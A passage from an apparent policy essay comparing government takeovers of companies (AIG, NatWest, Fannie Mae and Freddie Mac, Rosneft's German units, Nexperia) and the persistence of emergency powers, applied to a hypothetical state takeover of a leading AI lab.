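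The insurer AIG had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments and could not pay when those investments fell in value. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve offered it a loan of up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9 per cent stake and a new chief executive. AIG's directors accepted because the alternative was bankruptcy. Three independent trustees held the stake for the Treasury's benefit so that the central bank would not be running an insurer. A restructuring in January 2011 turned the government's claims into ordinary shares, and the Treasury then held 92 per cent of the company directly.

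AIG could repay much of its debt because it owned businesses that investors wanted. It raised about $20.5 billion in 2010 by listing AIA, its Asian life insurer, in Hong Kong, and over $14 billion more by selling its last AIA shares in 2012, according to *AIG repays U.S. government assistance “with a significant profit for taxpayers”* by Goldman Sachs, which worked on these sales. The Washington Examiner's *Treasury sells remaining shares of AIG* reports that the Treasury sold its own AIG shares in six offerings over 19 months. Each offering was above the Treasury's break-even price.

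The Federal Reserve received $17.7 billion of the $22.7 billion gain and the U.S. Treasury $5.0 billion. The Treasury's share depended heavily on the terms of the first loan, because about a third of the stock it sold had come from the trust, which had paid only $500,000 for its stake. A company run by AIG's former chief executive sued over those terms. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the stake, but he awarded no damages because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court threw out the claim in 2017, ruling that only AIG could have brought it.

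### Seventeen years at NatWest

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), later renamed NatWest, was one of the largest banks in the world when it nearly collapsed in 2008. The UK government spent £45.5 billion rescuing it and at one point owned as much as 84.4 per cent of the bank, according to the government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*. Ministers had a separate government-owned company, now called UK Government Investments, manage the shares.

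The state had paid an average of 502 pence a share, according to Scottish Financial News' *RBS-owner NatWest returns to full private ownership*. Its first sale, in August 2015, was at 330 pence, so it lost about a third of its money on those shares, and few ministers wanted to sell more at such prices. The bank lost money every year from 2008 to 2016, and until 2018 it faced an American penalty of unknown size for selling bad mortgage investments.

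The state remained NatWest's majority shareholder until March 2022, when a sale reduced its stake to 48.1 per cent, as City AM's *Natwest returns to private ownership* reports. Over half of the £24.8 billion from share sales came from a trading plan, begun in 2021, to sell shares on the market gradually. The government sold its last shares on 30 May 2025, by which time it had recovered about £35 billion, including dividends and fees.

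A separate company managed the government's shares in NatWest, but ministers still influenced the bank's affairs. In July 2023, when the state owned about 39 per cent, NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, admitted that she had discussed a politician's bank account with a journalist. The board backed her that evening. Within hours, news emerged that the Treasury and the prime minister's office had serious concerns, and she resigned. She might have had to leave any bank after such a breach, but few other investors with a stake that size could have changed a board's mind so quickly.

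The same government-owned company also managed the state's shares in Lloyds, another British bank. The government put £20.3 billion into the bank, got back £21.2 billion and sold its last shares in 2017, according to Retail Banker International's *UK government exit NatWest Group*. Lloyds had fewer problems to fix, and its share price recovered much sooner.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee that investors will be paid. Together they guarantee about half of outstanding American mortgage debt, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance*. When house prices fell, these guarantees threatened to bankrupt both companies, and FHFA put them into conservatorship on 6 September 2008.

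The Treasury promised to cover any shortfall. In return, each company gave it senior preferred shares, which at first paid a 10 per cent annual dividend, and a warrant to buy 79.9 per cent of its ordinary shares for almost nothing. The Treasury has not used the warrants, which expire in September 2028.

In August 2012, as the companies were becoming profitable again, the Treasury and FHFA changed the dividend so that each company had to pay the Treasury all of its net worth above a small reserve, which would shrink to zero by 2018. This became known as the profit sweep. Fannie Mae paid the Treasury $82.5 billion in 2013. Under the old terms it would have owed about $11.7 billion, 10 per cent of the $117 billion it had drawn or otherwise owed.

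Officials made the change because the companies had been borrowing from the Treasury to pay it dividends. Under the sweep, they would owe nothing in a quarter when they made no money. But the payments did not reduce the Treasury's original claim, so the companies could not pay their way out of government control or build up the capital they would need to survive on their own.

Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sued. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Housing Finance Agency had acted within its powers as conservator, because the law allows it to consider the public's interests as well as the company's. In 2023, a jury awarded shareholders $612 million for breach of their contractual rights. By then the two companies had paid the Treasury about $300 billion.

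The Treasury began to let them keep profits again in 2019, but on terms that still make it hard for them to leave government control. Each dollar a company adds to its net worth adds a dollar to what the Treasury can claim before other shareholders get anything. Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives its net worth on 30 June as $116.5 billion and the Treasury's claim as $234.2 billion. The company's net worth grew by $3.8 billion that quarter, so the claim was due to rise by the same amount in September.

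Neither Fannie Mae nor FHFA can end the conservatorship without the Treasury's consent, except by putting the company into receivership. FHFA's director, who could propose an exit, has also chaired Fannie Mae's board since March 2025.

In 2025 Trump suggested selling shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to the public while keeping both companies in partial conservatorship. On 20 October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to address the companies' ownership structure "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November the effort had collapsed, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026). The conservatorships have now lasted more than 18 years.

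### Six months in Germany, renewed six times

Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, owns two German companies with shares in three refineries. One of the refineries, at Schwedt, supplies Berlin and the surrounding region. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, business partners began to cut ties with the two companies. On 14 September the German government made the Bundesnetzagentur, its regulator for energy and telecoms networks, trustee of both companies. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* gives the partners' departure as the reason.

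Rosneft remained the owner, but the Bundesnetzagentur appointed the managing directors. The order lasted six months. The government could renew it for another six months as often as energy security required, as OSW's *Germany* (2025) explains. Rosneft challenged the order in court and lost. The government renewed it six times, with the last renewal running until 10 March 2026.

Germany then replaced the order instead of renewing it again. In February 2026 it added a section to its foreign trade act, and on 28 February it used that section to put the two companies under a new trusteeship, according to osna.fm's *Germany Places Rosneft Subsidiaries Under Trust Administration to Safeguard Energy Supply*. Reuters' *Berlin puts Rosneft units into trusteeship* (2026) describes the aim as long-term control. The new order has no end date. Rosneft sued again, but by late October the case was on hold,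 according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

Other governments have adjusted to the arrangement. On 20 February the European Commission approved the German economy ministry's "sole control" of the business, although Germany had bought no shares (Interfax, 2026). On 5 March the United States exempted the two companies from its sanctions on Russian oil indefinitely, replacing an exemption due to expire in April (Kędzierski, 2026, *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft's German assets from US sanctions*).

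### What separates quick exits from long ones?

People who design temporary takeovers have several ideas for ensuring that control ends. The table compares five of them with the six cases.

| Company | Years of control | End date in law? | Separate body in charge of the stake or company? | Ready buyers? | Revenue the state relied on? | Agreement on what should follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
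| General Motors | 4 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIG | 4 | No | Until 2011 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lloyds | 8 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NatWest | 17 | No | Yes | Yes, but at a loss | Some dividends | Mostly |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 18 so far | No | FHFA runs them, but the Treasury holds the shares | Not on the present terms | Yes, for some years | No |
| Rosneft's German units | 4 so far | Until 2026 | Yes | Few | No | No |

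**An end date in law** did not produce any of the four exits. Rosneft's German business, the only company in the table whose takeover began with a legal end date, is still under state control. This may be because German ministers could renew the trusteeship themselves. For the railways in 1920, the law that set the return date left any extension to Congress, which refused one. The warrants at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac expire in 2028, but that date is similarly weak because the Treasury and FHFA can amend them at any time.

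Officials can also set their own deadline, as the Treasury did with GM. It publicly promised to leave by March 2014, and although the promise had no legal force, breaking it would have been embarrassing.

Having a separate body hold the shares doesn't seem to affect how quickly a government exits either. One British company managed the stakes in both Lloyds and RBS, yet one exit took twice as long as the other. The US Treasury sold its GM shares itself and finished faster than either British exit. A separate body may still be useful in other ways, such as getting a good price.

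All four completed exits had buyers. Large investors could buy AIG's shares quickly because they knew what the company would be after the government left. RBS's shares also had buyers, but only at prices well below what the state had paid. The American government waited two years before accepting a loss on GM, and the British government waited much longer with RBS. Willingness to take a loss, which is not one of the five ideas in the table, therefore explains part of the difference between GM and RBS.

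Rosneft's units have fewer potential buyers. Germany plans to sell them, according to Interfax, but Rosneft still owns them, and a buyer would have to deal with sanctions and perhaps years of lawsuits.

Revenue may have delayed the US government's exit from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the early years. The Treasury introduced the profit sweep just as the companies became profitable, and it has received about $110 billion more from them than it put in. But revenue can't easily explain why the conservatorships continued after the companies stopped paying those dividends in 2019. Revenue also didn't stop the British government from selling its shares in NatWest, which paid it £4.9 billion in dividends.

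**Agreement on what should follow** fits best. Nearly everyone wanted GM, AIG and Lloyds to become ordinary private companies again. People disagree about almost every part of an exit for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, including whether the government should keep guaranteeing their securities and who should get the money. The Treasury's claim on the two companies was about $400 billion in early 2026, more than twice their net worth. Other shareholders would get nothing if the government insisted on the full claim, but they could make billions if it gave the claim up. Critics fear that this would enrich some of Trump's supporters and push up mortgage rates, according to GBH's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026).

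Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager and Trump donor whose fund has long held shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, wants the government to treat its claim on the companies as repaid. He argues that they have paid about $300 billion on advances of $191 billion (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). Even people who want the companies to leave conservatorship disagree about how they should do so, and Ackman rejects Trump's idea of a sale under partial conservatorship as unworkable.

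However, disagreement is easy to find in any case that hasn't ended, and people may have agreed about GM's future partly because an exit was already in sight. The exit from NatWest also wasn't quick, despite agreement.

A handful of selected cases cannot establish a cause. These six are well known, which is partly why they are here, and five of them began in the same crisis. Chance alone could produce an apparent pattern. Suppose coin flips decided each yes or no in the table. The probability that a given column would match the outcomes exactly, with a "yes" for all four exits and a "no" for both unfinished cases, is 1 in 64. The probability that at least one of five columns would do so is

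$$1 - \left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^5 \approx 8\%.$$

Allowing one mismatch raises the figure to about 44 per cent. Several entries in the table are matters of judgement, so a mismatch would be easy to overlook.

### Taking control of a successful lab

The companies rescued in 2008 were failing and needed money, but a state would probably take over a leading AI lab because the lab had succeeded in building models too dangerous or too useful to leave in private hands. The conditions that could end the takeover would therefore be different.

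Once GM had recovered enough to pay its own bills, the government had achieved its purpose and could get back some of its money by selling its shares. By contrast, if officials took control of an AI lab because its model could break into critical computer systems, the lab's progress would give them more reason to stay, since its next model would probably be better at doing so. If they had taken control by order, without buying shares, they would also have nothing to sell when they left.

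In these respects, the Rosneft trusteeship is a closer precedent than GM. Germany acted for national security reasons and paid nothing for the shares, so it has no investment to recover. Its control became indefinite within four years. But Germany objects mainly to the owner, so a sale could solve the problem, whereas selling an AI lab would not make its models less dangerous.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were failing in 2008 but have since become very profitable, which Ackman argues makes them politically useful. He warns that a Democratic administration could use its control over who gets a mortgage against Republicans, so he wants Trump to release the companies before leaving office. Ackman would profit from their release, but his point about political power does not depend on that. Officials who controlled a leading AI lab could similarly decide which companies, agencies and campaigns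 got its best models. An administration about to lose power might release the lab to keep it from its opponents, while one that had just won an election would have strong reasons to retain control.

Conservatorship is also based on the assumption that preserving a company is a fairly passive job. Fannie Mae does much the same work as it did in 2008, so its conservator can leave most decisions to managers and still hand back a recognizable company. A lab's conservator would have to decide what to train next, how much to spend and which risks to accept. After three years, its owners might not have approved any of the lab's most valuable models.

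Staff pay would be a problem much sooner. Fannie Mae needs FHFA's consent to agree new pay terms with its top executives, and GM's managers complained that federal pay limits made it harder to recruit. If a conservator suspended dividends and shareholder votes, as FHFA did, AI researchers' shares would also lose much of their value.

Owners of a successful lab would also be in a much stronger position than AIG's directors were in September 2008. They would not need the state's money, so they could refuse a bad offer and demand full compensation in court. A rescue stake is therefore an unlikely way for the state to take over a thriving lab, and an order or a trusteeship is more likely.

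A leading lab could fail financially, because developers spend enormous sums on chips and data centres before they know whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost. If investors lost confidence, a government that depended on the lab's models might take a rescue stake to keep it running, much as the US government did at GM. Officials could sell the shares once the lab could raise money from investors again. Before the sale, the defence and intelligence agencies that used its models would probably ask to keep some control.

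## Why emergency powers persist and which controls can be reversed

A government that gives a company back may keep some of the powers it took during the crisis, or find them easier to take again. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs called this pattern a ratchet and argued that it explained much of the growth of the US government in the twentieth century. According to a summary by the book's publisher, the free-market think tank Independent Institute, Higgs claims that a series of national crises wore down the old barriers to government growth and left legacies that outlasted each crisis.

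### How the ratchet works

An article from the Independent Institute divides a crisis episode into five stages: normal times, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normal. In a war or a depression, the public wants the government to act at once, so the government spends more and takes new powers. Higgs thinks officials often prefer orders to taxes because people notice the cost of a tax more. For example, an army that conscripts men at low pay looks cheaper than one that hires volunteers, although the conscripts bear the rest of the cost.

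When a crisis ends, the government gives up most of what it took. But by then some of the new agencies have defenders, and courts have approved some of the new powers. According to an encyclopedia entry on Econlib, wartime powers tend to remain in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

The last step in Higgs's argument is that emergency powers change what people believe. People who have watched the government run the railways find it less shocking the next time, so a power can lapse completely and still come back more easily. This is the hardest part of the argument to test, because nobody can observe how the second crisis would have gone without the first.

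The history of one American power fits the argument. A 1917 law on trading with the enemy let the president control certain financial dealings in wartime. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime to close the country's banks. Congress moved the law's peacetime powers into a new emergency statute in 1977. From 2001, presidents used that statute to keep export controls in force after the ordinary law had expired, until Congress made the controls permanent in 2018. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 had therefore relied for 17 years on emergency powers that began in the First World War.

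### How much remains after a crisis

A simple measure of the ratchet is the rise that remains after the crisis, divided by the rise at its peak:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{peak}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$

If everything goes back to normal, $R$ is 0. If nothing does, it is 1. US federal spending was about $0.7 billion in 1916, $18.5 billion in 1919 and $2.9 billion in 1927, so

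$$R = \frac{2.9 - 0.7}{18.5 - 0.7} \approx 12\%.$$

Consumer prices rose by almost 60 per cent between 1916 and 1919 and were still at about their 1919 level in 1927. The economy also grew, from roughly $50 billion in 1916 to $80 billion in 1919 and $96 billion in 1927. Adjusting for both changes makes the ratchet look smaller.

| Measure of federal spending | 1916 | 1919 | 1927 | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
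| Billions of dollars | 0.7 | 18.5 | 2.9 | 12% |
| Billions of dollars at 1916 prices | 0.7 | 11.7 | 1.8 | 10% |
| Share of national output | 1.4% | 23% | 3.0% | 7% |

Higgs's diagram would make the remaining increase look much larger. Its vertical axis shows the logarithm of the size of government, according to a passage quoted by Lanke (2014), so equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. Spending was 26 times its 1916 level at the peak and about four times that level in 1927. On a logarithmic scale, 43 per cent of the rise remained in 1927.

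The best scale depends on the question. A taxpayer probably cares most about the share of national output, while someone comparing the government with its old size might prefer a logarithmic scale. None of these figures measures power. Interest on the federal debt rose from about $20 million a year to nearly $800 million, which accounts for over a third of the lasting rise in dollars but gave officials no new authority. The 1920 law that strengthened the railway regulator gave officials a good deal of new authority at very little cost.

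The measure has the same weakness for AI. In the Fable 5 episode, the number of banned models went from zero to two and back to zero, so by this measure there was no ratchet. But the count leaves out the commitments Anthropic made to get the order lifted.

The measure also assumes that spending would otherwise have stayed at its 1916 level. In a discussion on Econlib (2014), one commenter pointed out that some of the main steps towards bigger government, such as the constitutional amendment allowing a federal income tax, came just before the First World War. The economist Tyler Cowen had offered Sweden as a counterexample to Higgs, since it built a large state while staying out of both world wars. Another commenter replied that Sweden had gone through the crises without the fighting, and that its spending also fell only part of the way back after 1945. That reply defends the theory but makes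 it harder to disprove, because few countries could provide a counterexample if a crisis next door counts as a crisis.

### Testing the argument

The best evidence for Higgs may be that national emergencies kept accumulating after Congress tried to limit them. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four. Under the Act, a new emergency lapses after a year by default, and Congress can overturn it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains these rules and gives a recent total of 48.

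The oldest emergency still in force concerns Iran. It was declared under the reformed law in November 1979 and has already lasted longer than Roosevelt's. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list updated in June 2026, records its latest renewal in November 2025.

The total of 48 exaggerates the problem. Many of these emergencies support sanctions on particular countries or people, and renewing the one on Iran continues a policy that most of Congress accepts. But the president can meet the yearly renewal deadline with a short notice, which doesn't require much thought.

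Congress has also extended many of its own sunset clauses, which give a law an expiry date. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, gave 16 surveillance provisions expiry dates. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. It has renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times, although it let the Act's harshest powers expire in 1953.

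Demobilization after 1945 is the strongest evidence against Higgs's view that emergency powers persist. The US armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years. The federal government ended most price controls in 1946 and sold or leased many of its war factories to private companies. Federal spending fell from about 41 per cent of national output in 1945 to about 11 per cent in 1948, compared with just under 10 per cent in 1940, so only about 6 per cent of the wartime increase remained. Higgs could answer that lawmakers still knew how to take the powers, since Congress quickly wrote the Defense Production Act on the model of the wartime laws when the Korean War began in 1950.

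Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting duty for AI developers is another possible counterexample, but a weak one. It ended the power in a day, but Biden had not imposed the duty in a crisis of the kind Higgs describes. The retreat was also short, as the Trump administration was asking OpenAI to delay a release seventeen months later.

A later version of the ratchet theory may fit AI better than the original. Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall extended the theory to overlapping crises, using the history of American nuclear weapons, according to an introduction published by the Independent Institute. The government built its first bombs out of fear of Nazi Germany, then kept building them out of fear of the Soviet Union. If each new AI model brings a new danger before officials have dealt with the last one, the government may never start giving up its emergency powers.

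### What happens in other countries

American history has only a few crises to study, so several researchers have compared many countries. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. If four in 100 democracies would normally start to decline in a given year, seven in 100 would do so under a state of emergency. Emergencies may not cause all of this difference, because governments declare them when a country is already in trouble.

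Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, partly avoided that problem by studying natural disasters, which no government chooses. They compared countries whose constitutions give the executive more or less advantage in an emergency, allowing for the severity of each disaster. More people died in countries where the executive gained more advantage. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

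Both results support Higgs's worry that officials will use a crisis for other purposes. They provide less evidence about his central claim, because neither study measured how much power remained years later, and both concern citizens' rights rather than control over companies.

### Nexperia: a suspended order and a divided company

A control is legally reversed when officials can no longer use the power, and practically reversed when the company regains roughly the position it had before. The Dutch government suspended its order on Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, within two months, but the company has since split in two.

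Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its European factories produce silicon wafers, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test the chips. On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economics minister, used the Goods Availability Act against the company, the first use of that law since 1952. He said Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign business that Zhang controlled.

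The order was to last no more than a year, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. It gave Karremans what the control profile calls a power to forbid. He could block decisions that might harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or continuity, but normal production could go on. In a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he denied that the state had taken control and described its role as supervisory.

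Two other interventions followed within days. Some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, which suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. On 4 October, China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and some customers had to halt production for lack of chips.

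Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after talks with China. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a response to Chinese goodwill over chip supplies. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Oualhadj and Karremans, 2025) records that he told parliament a month later that the cabinet was keeping the order in reserve. Under its original terms, the order should have expired by the end of September 2026, unless the suspension paused that period.

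The suspension did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, its Chinese owner, because the court's measures were still in force. *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) was corrected because an earlier version implied that it did. *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* (Just Auto) reports that in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and found that a split between the Chinese plants and the rest of the group had severely disrupted production.

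The Dutch side stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants. Wingtech's revenue for the first half of 2026 fell 94 per cent from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). By September, each half of Nexperia said it could manage without the other, according to Drimble's *Nexperia weer aan elkaar lijmen is een monsterklus* (2026).

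Relations were even worse by mid-November. Nexperia was suing Wingtech, Zhang and its own former Chinese arm for damages it put at $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026), and a Chinese court had frozen Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber allowed the officials it had appointed to look for outside investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Wingtech, which plans to appeal, says the penalties could reach €300 million. It also says that under the officials' plan, Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and only a minority of the rest (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). The officials deny that they are trying to divide or expropriate the business.

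Whether Nexperia has recovered depends on whether one looks at its Dutch-run business or at Wingtech. The Dutch-run business reported that revenue grew again in the third quarter of 2026 (ANP, *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak*, 2026), but Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 per cent of their value that year (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026).

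Nobody can say how much of the damage came from the minister's order. The court acted on the directors' complaint, and China chose its own response. The United States also extended its trade restrictions to companies like Nexperia on the day of the Dutch order, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese owned Nexperia* (2025). Karremans argues that without the order, European wafer production would soon have disappeared. Even if he is right, using his power to forbid set off or sped up events that he could not reverse by giving up that power.

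### Which forms can a state reverse?

The ratings below are judgements. They assume that each form of control has applied to an AI developer for about a year.

| Form of control | Ending the power in law | Restoring the company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Easy. A president revoked one in a day | Mostly possible, though officials keep what they have read |
| Pre-release testing | Easy if voluntary; otherwise it takes a new law | Mostly possible, apart from delayed launches |
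| Licence | Moderate. Legislators must repeal it, and an informal one leaves nothing to repeal | Partly possible. Rivals may have caught up |
| Embedded official | Easy. The official leaves | Mostly possible, though the official knows the company's secrets |
| Security requirement | Moderate. Agencies rarely want to relax one | Hard if foreign researchers have left |
| Exclusive contract | Moderate. It ends when the contract does | Hard for a lab that has lost its other customers |
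| Supply chain risk designation | Moderate. Officials can withdraw it, but courts may disagree about it | Partly possible. Some customers have switched |
| Export-control directive | Easy. Commerce lifted one in 18 days | Hard after a year offline, though possible after a few weeks |
| Defense Production Act order | Easy. It ends when the company fills the order | Mostly possible, unless the state received an altered model |
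| Passive stake | Moderate. The state needs a buyer and may have to accept a loss | Mostly possible, because managers made the decisions throughout |
| Golden share | Hard. The state has to agree to give it up | Mostly possible, apart from decisions it blocked |
| Forced merger | Moderate. A court or legislature can order a split | Very hard. The labs have shared their staff, methods and models |
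| Conservatorship | Hard without agreement on what should follow | Hard. The conservator has chosen a year of research |
| Hard nationalization | Moderate. The state can sell the company | Hard. Staff may have left, and the state may keep copies of the weights |

Stronger forms of state control can be easier to end in law than weaker ones. Britain has sold its steel industry more than once, while a golden share can stay in a company's charter for decades. But a golden share does less lasting harm than state ownership, because the company keeps its staff and research. The difference between ending control in law and undoing its effects in practice is greatest for a forced merger.

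Time affects the second column much more than the first. Lifting an export-control directive takes one decision whether it has lasted three weeks or three years. Fable 5 could return to customers who still wanted it, but after three years offline it would have been obsolete.

### What an AI developer could not get back

A state that has copied a model's weights can promise to delete them, but the developer has no reliable way to check that it did. If officials removed the safeguards from their copy, the developer can't put them back. The problem shrinks as newer models make the copy less useful, and a government could avoid it by using the model on the developer's servers.

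Disclosed methods are harder to contain because people remember them. An official who has learned why one training run succeeded and another failed might later work for a rival or a defence contractor. Court-awarded damages for a leaked secret don't restore its value.

Staff who left because of a citizenship rule or their objections to military work may not return when the rule or work ends, even though they are free to, because many will have new jobs and shares in another company by then. The few people who understood a particular system may also be working in different places.

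A pause in research can permanently damage a lab's position even if all its staff return. Suppose the state stops a lab's research for four months when the lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its lead falls to two months, and stays there if both labs then progress at the same speed. If the lab lost $20 million in sales a day, the government could pay it about $2.4 billion in compensation, but that would not restore the lead.

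The precedent would also survive a repeal. Before June 2026, nobody knew whether the government could take a leading model offline with a letter. Officials and developers now know that it can, within hours. This is close to Higgs's point about beliefs.

### Safeguards

End dates are the most common safeguard, and they work best when the official who holds the power can't extend it alone, as with the American railways. Short limits also reduce the practical damage, so a deadline of two or three weeks for an AI model would protect the developer far better than a one-year deadline.

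A company under emergency controls would be in a better position if national emergencies expired unless both houses of Congress voted to renew them. At present Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes 290 of the 435 members of the House and 67 of the 100 senators if everyone votes, so 34 senators can keep an emergency in force. Under a renewal rule, the president would need a majority in each house. Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border but could not override his veto, whereas under a renewal rule that emergency would have ended.

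The long life of the Defense Production Act suggests that requiring votes is not enough to limit emergency powers. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unlawful in countries that required a second chamber's approval, possibly because an extra requirement gives a government one more rule to break. The requirement would still help a company with access to independent courts, because the company could challenge a declaration that skipped the vote.

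Judges can fairly often reverse an emergency measure legally, but they can reverse its practical effects only if they act early, so court review helps most when they can suspend an order quickly. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures against Anthropic within four weeks. A Dutch company can challenge an order like Nexperia's, but Baker McKenzie notes that the order stays in force in the meantime. A Swiss court ruled against the bond write-off at Credit Suisse only after the bank had ceased to exist. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's warning from the 1952 steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and argues that both Congress and the courts must restrain Trump's use of them.

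A buy-back right would let former owners repurchase a nationalized company once the state no longer needed it. Britain has a version for land, named after Crichel Down, an estate that the Air Ministry took for bombing practice before the Second World War. When the Air Ministry no longer needed the land, another ministry kept it, and public anger led a minister to resign in 1954. Under the rules that followed, departments should normally offer surplus land back to its former owners at the current market price.

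Price would be the main difficulty in selling an AI developer back to its former owners. Suppose the state pays $1 trillion for a lab that is worth $2 trillion three years later. The former owners may not be able to afford the market price. If they could pay the original price, they would gain $1 trillion that public money may have helped to create. If the lab had lost value instead, they would leave the state with it. A compromise would be to charge the original price plus whatever the state had invested. The Crichel Down rules also make an exception for land whose character has materially changed, and after three years of state-directed research, almost any AI lab would fit that exception.
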